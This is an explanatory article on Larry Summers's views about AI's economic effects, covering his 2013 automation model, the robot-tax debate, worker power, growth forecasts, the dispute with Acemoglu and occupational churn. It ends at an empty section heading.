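# Larry Summers on the economics of AI and his two years on OpenAI's board

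## Who Summers is, and why he came to doubt that automation always creates enough jobs

Lawrence H. (Larry) Summers is an American economist and former Treasury Secretary who sat on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from November 2023 to November 2025. He became known as a macroeconomist at Harvard and was appointed chief economist of the World Bank in 1991. In 1993 he joined Bill Clinton's Treasury, which he led from 1999 to 2001. He was president of Harvard from 2001 to 2006, and in 2009 and 2010 he directed Barack Obama's National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy.

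Summers has given his views on AI mostly in conversation and in short columns. He commented regularly on *Wall Street Week*, a Bloomberg Television program, and reprinted his columns on his website. He also gave long interviews, including Joseph Walker's *Larry Summers — AGI and the Next Industrial Revolution*, about a year after he joined the board. Claims made this way tend to come without a model or data, which is one reason to look closely at his earlier, more academic work on automation.

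Much of what Summers says about AI concerns productivity growth, meaning the rise in output per hour worked or, where stated, in output per unit of labor and capital combined. Economists expect the largest gains from general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which spread through most of the economy and prompt further inventions. Summers came to compare AI with electricity and even fire, but Fortune (2024) reported that in March 2024 he expected no "productivity miracle" within three to five years. OpenAI's stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Nine years before ChatGPT existed, Summers had reopened the question of whether machines that capable would leave enough paid work for people.

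### The 2013 lecture

In the summer of 2013 he gave the Martin Feldstein Lecture at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organization that publishes and hosts much of American academic economics. He published the lecture in 2014 as *Economic Possibilities for Our Children*, a title taken from John Maynard Keynes's 1930 essay about life a century later. Summers looked one generation ahead instead.

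Summers began with the automation debate as his teachers at MIT had taught it to him in the early 1970s. The heirs of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, thought automation would eliminate jobs. Nearly all economists, with Robert Solow as their model, answered that more output means more income, and more income means more demand, so the jobs cannot all disappear. Summers had long thought the economists were plainly right, but he told the audience that he was now "not so completely certain."

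His main evidence was a plot of the share of men aged 25 to 54 without a job, adjusted for the business cycle and with the trend extended into the future. He chose this group because society most expects them to work. In the 1950s and 1960s, one in 20 of them was not working. He projected that a decade after the lecture, between one in six and one in seven would not be working, with a higher share among the less educated. He added that growing shares of national income were going to profits and to the top 1 percent.

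The plot shows men leaving work, but it cannot establish that machines were the cause, and the trend began well before computers mattered to most employers. Summers granted that disability insurance may discourage work, but he thought technological and social change explained much of the growth in the disability rolls.

To tie the trends together he offered what he preferred to call a metaphor. Textbooks write output as Y = F(K, L), where K is capital (machines, buildings, software) and L is labor. With only these two inputs, more capital always raises the wage, because each worker has more to work with. Summers gave capital a second use, in which a machine does exactly what a worker did:

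Y = F(βK, L + λ(1 − β)K)

A share β of the capital works alongside people. The rest replaces them, and each unit of it does the work of λ workers. If K1 is the capital that helps workers, K2 is the capital that replaces them, and L is human labor, then output is Y = F(K1, L + λK2).

Owners move capital between the two uses until both pay the same. One more unit of K1 earns the extra output it produces. One more unit of K2 earns λ times the wage, since it replaces λ workers. When λ rises, replacing workers pays better, so owners shift machines from K1 to K2. The economy then has more effective labor and less capital supporting it, so each extra worker adds less and the wage falls. Output still rises, because nobody has to use the new option unless it yields more. With output higher and wages lower, the owners' share rises.

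How far the wage falls depends on F. Take a standard form, F = K1^(1/3) × (L + λK2)^(2/3). Equal returns require (L + λK2)/K1 = 2λ, and the wage works out at (2/3) × (2λ)^(−1/3). Doubling λ therefore multiplies the wage by 2^(−1/3), or 0.79, a cut of about 21 percent. The formula applies once capital is ample enough for owners to use some of it to replace workers, which here means K above L/(2λ). K itself does not appear in the wage formula. Past that threshold, piling up more machines does nothing for pay, and the textbook promise fails. An economy with one unit of labor and two of capital looks like this:

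| | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital working alongside labor (K1) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Capital replacing labor (K2) | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Output | 1.59 | 2.10 |
| Wage | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Labor's share of output | 33% | 20% |

The result depends on the plus sign in L + λK2, which makes machines perfect substitutes for workers. However many machines there are, the next one can still take over anything a person does. If machines could do only some tasks, the remaining tasks would become the bottleneck, and people who perform them could earn more as the machines improved. The model explains low pay but not joblessness, since everyone in it who wants a job has one. To connect the two, Summers used the observation that people with higher wages now work longer hours than people with lower wages. He expected falling wages to lead some people to stop working, and thought some kinds of labor might no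 longer earn enough to live on.

Because the model has a single good, it also leaves out what people choose to buy. Summers took that up separately, with an example from the economist William Nordhaus. Lighting became vastly cheaper to produce, yet the industry shrank as an employer, because the amount of light people bought responded weakly to the price, which economists call a low elasticity of demand. Summers thought the same was happening across manufacturing. Between the early 1980s and September 2012, the US consumer price index for televisions fell from 100 to 5, while the index for college tuition rose to 706. Work and spending shift toward sectors such as health care and education, where productivity grows slowly. He used this to reconcile two gloomy forecasts that seem to contradict each other, one in which machines take the jobs and one in which productivity stalls. But the shift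 is also a reason to doubt his worry about jobs, because the official projections he showed had health care and social assistance adding the most.

John Cochrane was among the economists who were unpersuaded. In *Larry Summers' Martin Feldstein Speech* (2014), a post on his blog The Grumpy Economist, he said he might call the talk "neo-Luddite" if the word had no negative connotations, because Summers feared that technical change would hurt workers this time, unlike all the other times.

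A year after the lecture, Summers (2014) made the argument for a general audience in *The Economic Challenge of the Future*, a *Wall Street Journal* article. He wrote that the challenge for millennia had been to produce enough goods, but that the coming one would be to provide enough good jobs. Farm workers replaced by machines could move into factories and services. He argued that software would spread faster and reach more of the economy, and that because it is general-purpose, even the jobs it creates may not last. His example was the video recorder, which supposedly threatened cinemas but created temporary work at Blockbuster. He expected that within a generation taxis would have no drivers and software would handle call centers, routine news and financial analysis.

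Summers also predicted in the essay that one in six men aged 25 to 54 would be out of work once the economy returned to normal, and that a quarter would be a generation later if trends continued. In Bureau of Labor Statistics data for 2024, about 86 percent of these men had jobs, leaving roughly one in seven without. That is at the favorable end of the range he gave in 2013 and below the one in six he predicted in 2014. The share without work had fallen since he wrote, rather than rising as his extrapolation assumed, though his forecast for the 2040s could still come true.

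### Two quarrels in 2017

In March 2017 Steven Mnuchin, the new Treasury Secretary, told the news site Axios that AI would not take American jobs for another 50 to 100 years and that the matter was not on his radar screen. Fortune (2017) reported outrage at the remark, which came days before an NBER study linked each robot added between 1990 and 2007 to the loss of 6.2 jobs.

On his website, Summers (2017) compared the remark to climate change denial and creationism. He thought no one could defend the idea that the effects were half a century off. Self-driving vehicles alone, he wrote, would affect millions of driving and car-related jobs within 15 years, even on conservative projections. He accepted that people could reasonably dispute whether technological change is good on balance, which he thought it was, and whether it creates more jobs than it destroys, which he found much less clear.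 He added that almost every economist who had studied the question thought technology had done more than trade to change wages and employment.

Summers and Mnuchin disagreed partly over what counts as AI. Mnuchin did not include self-driving cars, which he considered computers using existing technology, according to Engadget's *Treasury secretary doesn't see AI as a threat to jobs* (2017). DeLong (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Artificial Problems*, judged that the two men differed mostly in emphasis, with Mnuchin defining the subject narrowly. That seems too generous to Mnuchin. A Treasury Secretary has to care about displaced drivers whether or not he calls the software AI, and ChatGPT arrived less than six years into the half century he had forecast. Summers's own prediction runs to 2032, and it could hardly turn out wrong because "affect" is such a vague verb.

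His other target that month was a man he usually agreed with. Bill Gates had proposed a tax on robots. If a factory worker does $50,000 worth of work, Gates argued in the words that Marketplace's *Former Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers says taxing robots makes no sense* (2017) reprinted, the government taxes that income, so it should tax a robot that does the same job at a similar level. Summers shared Gates's worry about displaced workers and rejected the remedy. In a *Financial Times* column, Summers (2017), in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical*, gave these reasons:

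- Robots are no special case. Boarding-pass kiosks, word processors and mobile banking save labor too, and vaccines destroy jobs in medicine. He doubted that experts could separate labor-saving inventions from labor-enhancing ones, or that the tax authorities could administer the distinction.
- Much innovation makes products better, as when robots help surgeons operate. Innovators capture only a small part of that benefit, so the case for subsidizing such capital is as good as the case for taxing it.
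- A tax shrinks the total. If 50 people can build robots that do the work of 100, a high enough tax stops them. Society would do better to take the extra output and use taxes and transfers to protect those who lose their jobs. He called the alternative "protectionism against progress."
- Production can move abroad to escape the tax.

Instead of the tax, he suggested better education and retraining, wage subsidies for the groups with the worst employment problems, infrastructure spending and possibly direct public employment. Bruegel (2017), a Brussels think tank, described similar proposals from others to cut payroll taxes, which fall most heavily on low earners, and to spread income from capital more widely.

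The column is weakest where it treats the existing tax system as neutral. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxed labor at an effective rate above 25 percent and, after the 2017 tax cuts, taxed equipment and software at about 5 percent. A firm may therefore replace a worker with a machine that is barely better, or even slightly worse, because its tax bill will be smaller. They would prefer to correct this by lowering taxes on labor and raising them on capital, but a tax on automation becomes useful when governments cannot do that. Gates returned to this point in August 2026, saying that employers pay payroll tax on a hire but can usually write off a robot immediately (Fortune, 2026). He now wants to tax AI tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, as well as robots.

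Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), disputed the claim that it is always better to enlarge total output and redistribute it. Summers's version of the claim holds if the government can identify the losers and compensate them cheaply. In their model it can't, because it sees people's incomes but not which of them are stuck in routine work. A tax on robots supports routine workers' wages directly. They found such a tax optimal while the current routine workers, who are too far into their careers to switch, remain in the workforce. After those workers retire, the optimal rate is zero.

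Summers's own 2013 model supports the same conclusion. In the λ = 2 economy above, a 20 percent tax on the earnings of worker-replacing capital raises the wage by about 8 percent and reduces output by about 0.6 percent. The loss is small because capital earns the same at the margin in either use, so moving a little of it away from replacing workers barely reduces output. This calculation assumes that the capital stays in the country and that officials can tell K2 from K1. The column's two practical objections are to these assumptions, and they are stronger than its argument about the size of the total.

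### Pay, productivity and worker power

While Summers was arguing in public that technology was already reshaping work, he and Anna Stansbury, then a doctoral student at Harvard, were testing how much of the past it could explain. *Productivity and Pay*, the first paper they wrote together, circulated in 2017 and tested whether pay still rises faster in the years when productivity does. Many people had read a well-known chart, in which American productivity pulls away from the pay of typical workers after 1973, as proof that productivity no longer helps workers. Using postwar US data, Stansbury and Summers regressed changes in pay on changes in productivity, smoothed over three years, and controlled for unemployment. An extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with 0.7 to 1 point of extra growth in average and median pay, and 0.4 to 0.7 points for production and nonsupervisory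 workers.

So the link had survived, and something else was holding typical pay down. The paper tested whether technology was the cause. Faster technological progress should show up as faster productivity growth, so if technology were driving inequality, the gap between high and typical pay should widen most when productivity grows fastest. The paper found little sign of this. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a research group close to the labor movement, replied that minor changes in how the paper handled unemployment substantially weakened some of the results, and it called the paper's claims for productivity oversized.

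The second paper, *Declining worker power and American economic performance* (Stansbury and Summers, 2020), proposed a cause. It argued that American workers had lost much of their ability to claim a share of their employers' profits. Economists call this share a rent, which here means pay above what a worker would get in a competitive market without bargaining power. Stansbury and Summers measured these rents by using the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to compare similar workers who differed in union coverage, industry or size of employer. They counted the whole union premium as rent, but only half of the industry and firm-size premiums, since some of those differences may reflect unmeasured skill or worse working conditions.

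In their full paper in *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*, they estimated that these rents fell from 11.7 percent of net value added in nonfinancial corporations in 1982 to 5.9 percent in 2016. The union part fell from 3.0 to 0.9 percent as private-sector union membership, once a third of workers, dropped toward 6 percent. The industry part fell from 5.0 to 2.6 percent and the firm-size part from 3.7 to 2.5 percent. They estimated that the total decline was large enough to account for the entire fall in labor's share of corporate income.

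Several of their findings are evidence against technology as the main cause. In 29 industries that produced 73 percent of the decline, returns to capital rose, which suggests that shareholders received at least part of what workers lost. Profits should have fallen if new machines or cheap imports had simply competed the rents away. Unionization fell at similar rates in sectors with very different exposure to technology and trade. Other rich countries adopted the same technologies, but most saw smaller drops in labor's share. Unemployment also fell over the period, whereas a wave of displacement would tend to raise it.

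Steven Davis, an economist who discussed the paper at Brookings, accepted that the average worker's premium had shrunk but doubted the rest of the arithmetic. The survey caps the highest reported earnings, and many top earners do not answer it, so it can miss rents that moved from ordinary workers to executives and financiers. He also gave technology and trade a larger role. Factory production workers, who had long been heavily unionized, fell from 16.3 percent of nonfarm employees in 1977 to 6 percent in 2016. He calculated that this shift alone could explain 17 to 25 percent of the fall in private-sector union membership. Davis's objection leaves the size of the total loss uncertain, but even by his estimate, the shift does not explain most of the decline in unions.

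The 2020 Brookings paper is hard to reconcile with Summers's earlier view. In 2013 he took the rising profit share as a sign that capital was replacing labor, but in the Brookings paper he attributed it to weaker unions and more demanding shareholders. The model can still describe what very capable machines could do to wages, but it loses most of its support from the decades before generative AI. DeLong had raised the possibility of a later effect when the first paper appeared. Asked in effect whether technology had driven inequality, he wrote in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* that he would answer "not yet" rather than "no," because the past may be a poor guide to the future.

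## How much, and how soon, Summers expects AI to raise growth

Nine days after ChatGPT came out, Summers said it could be in line with the invention of the wheel and the discovery of fire, according to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of a video (2022).

By 2024, when he was on OpenAI's board, he thought AI might exceed both. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, which appears as CFR's *C. Peter McColough Series on International Economics With Lawrence H. Summers*, he pointed out that having a wheel did not produce better wheels, whereas AI might produce smarter AI. He saw a 50 percent chance that historians in 2300 will treat the wars and rivalries of 2020 to 2040 as minor beside the groundwork for AI. That October he told Walker that "electricity doesn't make more electricity," while AI "has the capacity to be self-improving." (He said the same of fire, which does of course make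 more fire, though not a better kind.)

These comparisons contain two claims. The first is that AI will spread through the whole economy, as electricity did. That would make people much richer, but growth could return to normal once it had spread. The second is that AI will speed up its own improvement, in which case the growth rate might keep rising. A company's use of AI to answer customers' emails supports the first claim but provides almost no evidence for the second.

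Self-improvement is also less new than Summers's line suggests. Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades, although research that hardly needs people would be new. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in a passage that Conversable Economist (2026) reprinted, wrote that many earlier general-purpose technologies automated part of the work of producing ideas, apparently without changing America's long-run growth rate.

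### Self-improvement at the AI companies

In September 2025 Summers said the leading AI companies already expected AI to replace a substantial part of their programming and research staff within months rather than years. He thought this raised the chance of a sharp break in the pace of progress within a decade. He said he was open to that idea but not confident of it.

By mid-2026 the programming half had some support. Jones thought AI had clearly begun to raise software engineers' productivity, according to *AI与我们的经济未来* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese translation of one of his articles. Higher productivity doesn't necessarily mean AI is replacing engineers, since people who work faster may be given more to do.

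In 2024, Walker asked Summers how much of AI researchers' time went on tasks that AI would do for them in five years. Summers said he would be surprised if the share was below 25 percent or above 75 percent. Less than a year later, he was passing on the AI companies' own, much shorter timetable for something similar. The companies knew their plans better than anyone, but they also had a commercial reason to predict fast progress.

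Research also involves choosing what to work on. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) pointed out that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If AI improves faster at coding than at these choices, research will speed up less than coding does. That matters for Summers's argument because he told Walker that new ideas were an underrated constraint on AI progress. He expected chips to be the main limit in the near term and energy later, and better code alone does little to relieve either.

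### Why growth might not keep accelerating

Walker also asked for the best argument against ever-increasing growth. Summers went back to the point about lighting from his 2013 lecture. He argued that unless demand is highly elastic, a fast-improving sector shrinks as a share of the economy, so its progress adds less and less to overall growth. Farming, for example, became far more productive, but people wanted only so much food.

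Suppose an economy has two sectors, and people start by spending equally on each. Productivity grows 10 percent a year in one and 1 percent in the other, and people always buy the two products in the same proportions. After 20 years the fast sector's product costs (1.01/1.10)^20, or about 18 percent, of what it used to cost relative to the slow one. For every dollar people spend on the slow product they now spend 18 cents on the fast one, which is 15 percent of the total. Overall growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by spending:

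| Year | Fast sector's share of spending | Overall productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 30% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 15% | 2.4% |
| 40 | 3% | 1.3% |

The fast sector is still improving by 10 percent a year, but its output has become too cheap to matter much to the total. The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle made the same prediction for AI in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). She noted that electricity generation is only about 2 percent of Britain's GDP, although the economy could not run without it.

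The result depends heavily on what people buy. If a 1 percent fall in the fast product's relative price raises relative purchases by 1 percent, spending stays evenly split and growth stays at 5.5 percent. If it raises them by 2 percent, the fast sector has 85 percent of spending after 20 years and growth rises to 8.6 percent. When he spoke to Walker, Summers expected the fast sector's share of spending to shrink. By September 2025 he was saying that anyone highly confident about how purchases respond to prices over the very long run was probably making a mistake, which is a fair criticism of his own argument.

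AI might also learn to do the slow sector's work. If it raised productivity growth there from 1 to 5 percent in year 20, overall growth would rise from 2.4 to 5.8 percent. By then, an extra percentage point of productivity growth in the slow sector would add more than five times as much to overall growth as one in the fast sector.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built a model around these slow tasks, which they call weak links. Every task in it is essential. Even with unlimited amounts of everything else, the economy can produce no more than its scarcest task allows. They estimated that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, 87 percent of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would have disappeared. Growth came mostly from handing more tasks to machines. (To measure which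 tasks businesses automated and when, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a step they call "heroic," so the exact percentage deserves some suspicion.)

They then ran the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, because machines must first take over the last weak links. Jones calculated that replacing all cognitive labor, about half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent, as Conversable Economist reported. Spread over 20 years, that is about 0.9 percentage points of growth a year. Jones now has an interest in the subject because he has been on leave from Stanford since June 30, 2026, as a paid employee of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He had finished the article before the company approached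 him, according to the note on the author in 冷眸.

Summers's argument about how people divide their spending doesn't fully answer Walker, who had asked about a loop in which AI automates research. That research could speed up the slow sectors too. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that research has weak links of its own, so growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" in producing ideas as well as goods. For example, even if an AI could design a thousand drugs in an afternoon, the drugs would still have to go through clinical trials.

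The argument also seems inconsistent with Summers's own view of what AI will be able to do. In March 2024 he said that over a generation it offered the prospect of replacing "almost all forms of human labor" (Daniel 2024, *Larry Summers, now an OpenAI board member, thinks AI could replace*). If so, there may be few weak links left. On his account, the remaining ones are activities that inherently take time or another person. He told Walker that 20 minutes of intimacy will always take 20 minutes. But people would have to spend a very large part of their incomes on such activities for these to hold back the whole economy.

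### Between the AI researchers and the economists

Walker asked about growth ten times faster than today's, which Summers took to mean productivity doubling every four years. Summers found that "hard to imagine," because there are limits to how much people can speed up construction and planning. But he thought a substantial acceleration was possible, and pointed out that the growth after the Industrial Revolution was probably unimaginable beforehand.

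In September 2025 Summers placed himself between two groups. He said people at the cutting edge of AI research tend to talk about 10 percent productivity growth and 25 percent unemployment, and would find his views limited. Many economists with a more conventional approach expected less than he did. He gave no figure of his own, so his position is consistent with a wide range of forecasts.

Summers did give a comparison that roughly implies a growth rate. His grandmother, born around 1900, lived until the early 1970s and saw electrification, radio, television and indoor plumbing arrive, and child deaths become rare. He thought she had seen three or four times as much fundamental change as he had, and that his granddaughter's life might be more like hers. American output per hour grew by about 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973. A return to that pace would be very good by recent standards,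 but far below 10 percent. It would not require self-improving AI, which Summers treated as a further possibility.

Later forecasts still differ widely. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think AI's capabilities are already exploding, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Anthropic's scenarios, which Coyle cites, range from 2.4 to 15.4 percent a year, with 12 percent unemployment in the fastest. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger who heard Jones speak, expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger mainly expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes, so much of the disagreement is about when the weak links will be automated.

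### The dispute with Acemoglu

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) rests on a standard rule for small changes. To find how much a technology raises productivity across the economy, multiply the share of the economy's tasks it affects by the average cost it saves on them. He applied it to the next ten years:

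1. AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their share of GDP.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI on about 23 percent of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks.
3. Experiments with early AI tools suggested savings of about 27 percent on labor. Labor is only part of the cost of a task, so the saving on total cost is about 14 percent.
4. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the whole decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

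Summers told Walker that he had huge respect for Acemoglu but was not convinced. He said Acemoglu's analysis "leaves out entirely" the chance that AI will speed up natural and social science or improve decisions. He likened it to an IBM analysis that supposedly put the world market at five mainframes, and to AT&T's failure to imagine demand for a million cell phones. The IBM story is probably a legend, but multiplying today's tasks by today's savings does leave out the value of things nobody makes yet.

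Acemoglu had already explained in the paper that he left out revolutionary effects on science because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely to matter within ten years. Summers expected no productivity miracle before 2027 to 2029, and the decade Acemoglu's estimate covers ends around 2034, so their disagreement about that decade is over its second half.

Acemoglu's inputs look weaker than his method. The experiments he used tested the chatbots and coding assistants of 2023, and companies now give AI whole projects. If they used it on all the tasks in his first step, and it saved twice as much on each, the gain would be 5.7 percent over the decade, or nearly 0.6 points a year. Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of his choices, calculated 0.7 points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti. That would be a large improvement, and it leaves out science.

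The other half of Summers's objection, about better decisions, is weaker. He expected AI to improve economic forecasts, just as weather forecasters have gained about a day of range per decade. But he said Obama's 2009 stimulus was too small because Congress wouldn't accept a larger one, not because the administration had misjudged the economics. He argued that politicians would have supported the right amount more readily if economists had been able to show clearly what it was. He may be right, but members of Congress often have reasons to vote no that a better forecast wouldn't change.

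### How soon

Summers has said repeatedly, in nearly the same words, that technological change arrives later than people expect and then moves faster than they believed possible. This rule is almost impossible to refute because it fits both a slow year and a fast one. His warning in March 2024 against expecting a miracle in three to five years was more useful because its time frame makes it testable.

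He based the warning on the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity can fall before it rises. Companies first spend years developing a technology and learning to use it. Those hours count as work, but the knowledge gained doesn't count as output. His example was self-driving cars. Tens or even hundreds of thousands of people had worked on them for years, but he said no driver had lost a job as a result.

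Summers has used the example of Alan Greenspan, the former Federal Reserve chairman, to argue both for and against expecting AI to raise productivity growth soon. In the mid-1990s Greenspan concluded, before the statistics showed it, that productivity growth was picking up, so he saw less need to raise interest rates. At CFR in 2024, Summers said Greenspan had been right, but that the gains came from computer investments companies had made in the 1980s, not from the internet. He took this as a reason to expect a long wait for gains from AI. In September 2025 he judged that the anecdotes about AI were stronger and more widespread than Greenspan's in 1995 and pointed toward an acceleration in productivity, though he added that anecdotes had misled people at other times.

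Official statistics do not yet show a surge in productivity from AI. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) cited a San Francisco Fed measure showing that labor productivity had grown only 0.2 percent in a year, after removing the effect of working people and machines harder. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found small effects so far and thought the recent pickup in productivity probably reflected factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

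Jason Furman, who chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, is somewhat more hopeful. In July, 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, reported Furman's calculation that US labor productivity had grown 2.1 percent a year since late 2019 and that AI had contributed perhaps half a percentage point in total since then. Furman said perhaps one company in ten had learned to use AI very effectively, while most had barely begun and some were still on the downward part of the J-curve. He expected productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, not 10.

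Summers's March 2024 forecast is therefore holding up better than his optimism of September 2025. The earliest date in the forecast is March 2027, so a late surge in growth could still prove it wrong.

### Interest rates, secular stagnation and the bubble question

AI can raise growth before it makes anyone more productive, because building data centers adds to demand. In July 2026 Furman thought AI still affected the American economy mainly through this demand, and he told 冯 that the construction was pushing up prices and employment. Carollo and colleagues also found that prices had risen for direct inputs such as memory chips.

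This spending bears on secular stagnation, the thesis for which Summers was best known in the 2010s and which he revived from the 1930s economist Alvin Hansen. In secular stagnation, people persistently want to save more than businesses want to invest. Interest rates should then fall until the two match, but they can only fall so far, as Summers explained in Harvard Magazine's *Larry Summers reflects on matters economic, educational, and political* (2016). If rates get stuck too high for the two to match, spending is too weak and growth suffers.

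An AI boom, by contrast, raises the neutral interest rate, the rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slumps. Companies that borrow to build data centers use up savings, and households that expect to be richer later may save less now. But if machines shift income from workers to owners, as in Summers's 2013 model, saving could rise and push the rate back down, because the rich save a larger share of what they earn. Some of the economists in Slow Boring's *Larry Summers isn’t worried about secular stagnation anymore* blamed this same effect for the original stagnation.

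Summers came to think the neutral rate had risen. At CFR in 2024 he put it at 4.5 percent, against the Fed's 2.5, and attributed the rise to budget deficits and investment in climate and resilience, not to AI. In autumn 2025 he told Zeballos-Roig, a reporter for Quartz, that it was closer to 4 percent. He also said in that interview that optimism about AI was helping to offset the damage from tariffs. It follows easily from his theory that investment in data centers could end secular stagnation, but he did not draw that conclusion in these interviews.

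The theory also complicates the Greenspan comparison. Faster productivity growth restrains inflation, which is a reason for lower interest rates, but it also attracts investment, which is a reason for higher ones. In 2025 the investment was under way but the productivity gains had mostly not appeared, which fits Summers's complaint to Zeballos-Roig that the Fed was leaning too far toward cutting rates.

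He was more guarded about whether the boom was a bubble. In January 2025 he warned of froth in asset prices generally (Hetzner, 2025, *Larry Summers warns bubbling asset prices are hitting levels of froth*). Asked about AI that September, he declined to judge anyone's market valuation. He told Zeballos-Roig he was sure "we have not seen the last technological bubble," but that one could argue the market was where it had been in 1997, with substantial gains still to come. He would not choose between the two readings, and he advised people against trying to time markets. As a director of OpenAI he could hardly have called the boom a bubble in public, so his caution is weak evidence of what he thought.

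## Which jobs Summers expects AI to change, and what he wants governments to do

In 2014 Summers expected software to replace taxi drivers and call-center staff. By 2023 he was talking about doctors. "More and more, I think ChatGPT is coming for the cognitive class," he wrote on X that April (Confino, 2023). The cognitive class here means people paid mainly to think, write, calculate or advise. He had made the claim by April 7, the date of a video listed by Harvard Kennedy School (2023).

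Summers expects AI to replace what doctors do before it changes what nurses do. A doctor listens to symptoms and compares them with many earlier cases, which AI does well. A nurse helps a patient out of bed or calms someone before surgery. If AI makes diagnosis cheap, diagnostic skill will no longer be scarce, and more of what patients still need from people will be personal. Summers said AI threatens IQ more than EQ, or emotional intelligence. In NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *The Economics of AI* (2024), he gave the example of House, the television doctor, whose diagnoses he expected AI to match before it could hold a frightened patient's hand. In an early 2024 podcast with Mounk, *Larry Summers on What Went Wrong on Campus*, he added originality and iconoclasm to the skills he expected to gain value.

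The order seems plausible, but it doesn't follow that nurses will be paid more. Pay also depends on how many people can do a job, and displaced analysts might crowd into caring work and hold wages down. Emotional work isn't entirely safe either. In September 2025 Summers worried that AI companions, together with Netflix and food delivery, would give people less reason to leave home and meet each other. The MIT economist David Autor sees another way for nurses to gain, by doing part of a doctor's job. He argues that AI could let more workers make decisions now reserved for elite experts, including some in medical care.

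Jason Furman tested a similar idea against his own career. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), he judged that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the 35-person Council of Economic Advisers did when he chaired it. He thought AI could do 95 percent of the work he did there as a junior staffer in the 1990s, but not the chair's job, which is largely meetings, briefings and persuasion. That fits Summers's distinction, although Furman stressed that the content of the job matters, not how clever or senior the person is. This is one economist's judgment of what AI could do, and employers may act on it slowly or not at all.

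Summers told GZERO Media that AI would affect most sectors less than many people feared over three years and more over 10 or 15. He was looking a generation ahead in March 2024 when he talked about AI replacing almost all human labor, which by Daniel's account included building homes. Over that period, having emotional skills may only mean that a worker is replaced last.

### A century of changing occupations

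Summers had meanwhile been studying how fast technology changed work in the past. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) uses the share of American workers in each occupation from 1880 onward to measure "churn," or how much the mix of occupations changes from one period to the next. The simplest measure of this kind adds up the size of every occupation's gain or loss in share. If farming loses 4 percentage points and office work gains 4, churn is 8 points. Such a measure doesn't show why the mix changed, and it misses changes in what people do within an occupation.

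Farmers and farm laborers were 41 percent of workers in 1880 and 6 percent in 1960. The blue-collar share stayed near 40 percent until 1960, then fell by ten percentage points by 1980. The mix of occupations changed fastest between 1940 and 1970, when farm work was still disappearing and clerical work was growing quickly. It was most stable from 1990 to 2017.

These dates fit poorly with the 2013 lecture. Summers gave it in the middle of the calmest period, and the period of greatest churn included the 1950s and 1960s, when nearly all men of prime working age had jobs. Evidently, the kinds of jobs people do can change rapidly while jobs remain plentiful.

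The study found four recent shifts that might be early signs of disruption by AI:

- Since 2016, employment has moved toward more skilled work. Before that, it had grown at both the top and the bottom of the pay scale.
- Low-paid service jobs stopped growing in the 2010s. Deming and colleagues attributed this more to rising wages and scarce workers than to automation.
- Science, technology, engineering and mathematics jobs rose from 6.5 percent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024, alongside heavy investment in computing.
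- Retail sales lost 850,000 jobs between 2013 and 2023 while productivity in the industry surged. Online shops had been early users of AI to recommend products, set prices and stock warehouses.

Retail is the strongest of the four examples, but ordinary websites and delivery vans could explain much of the decline. The study found that churn after the pandemic was higher than in any period since the 1970s, but the pandemic itself is an obvious alternative explanation. According to the study, it was too early to see a direct effect of ChatGPT.

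Its near-term forecast was also milder than Summers's post. The forecast was that AI would do more to raise what employers expect of knowledge workers than to replace them, because the demand for good ideas and analysis may be nearly unlimited.

Summers forecasts a slow start, which fits the pace of past change. Inventors built steam-powered machines in the early 1800s, but farmers began to mechanize with steam only in the 1860s. The faster change he describes later has no historical precedent. If AI took over 90 percent of today's work in 30 years, that would be 30 percentage points a decade, about seven times the pace at which Americans left farming. A decline of 4 points a decade can happen largely through retirement, as children choose different work from their parents, but at 30 points many people would lose their jobs in mid-career.

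### What has happened to jobs so far

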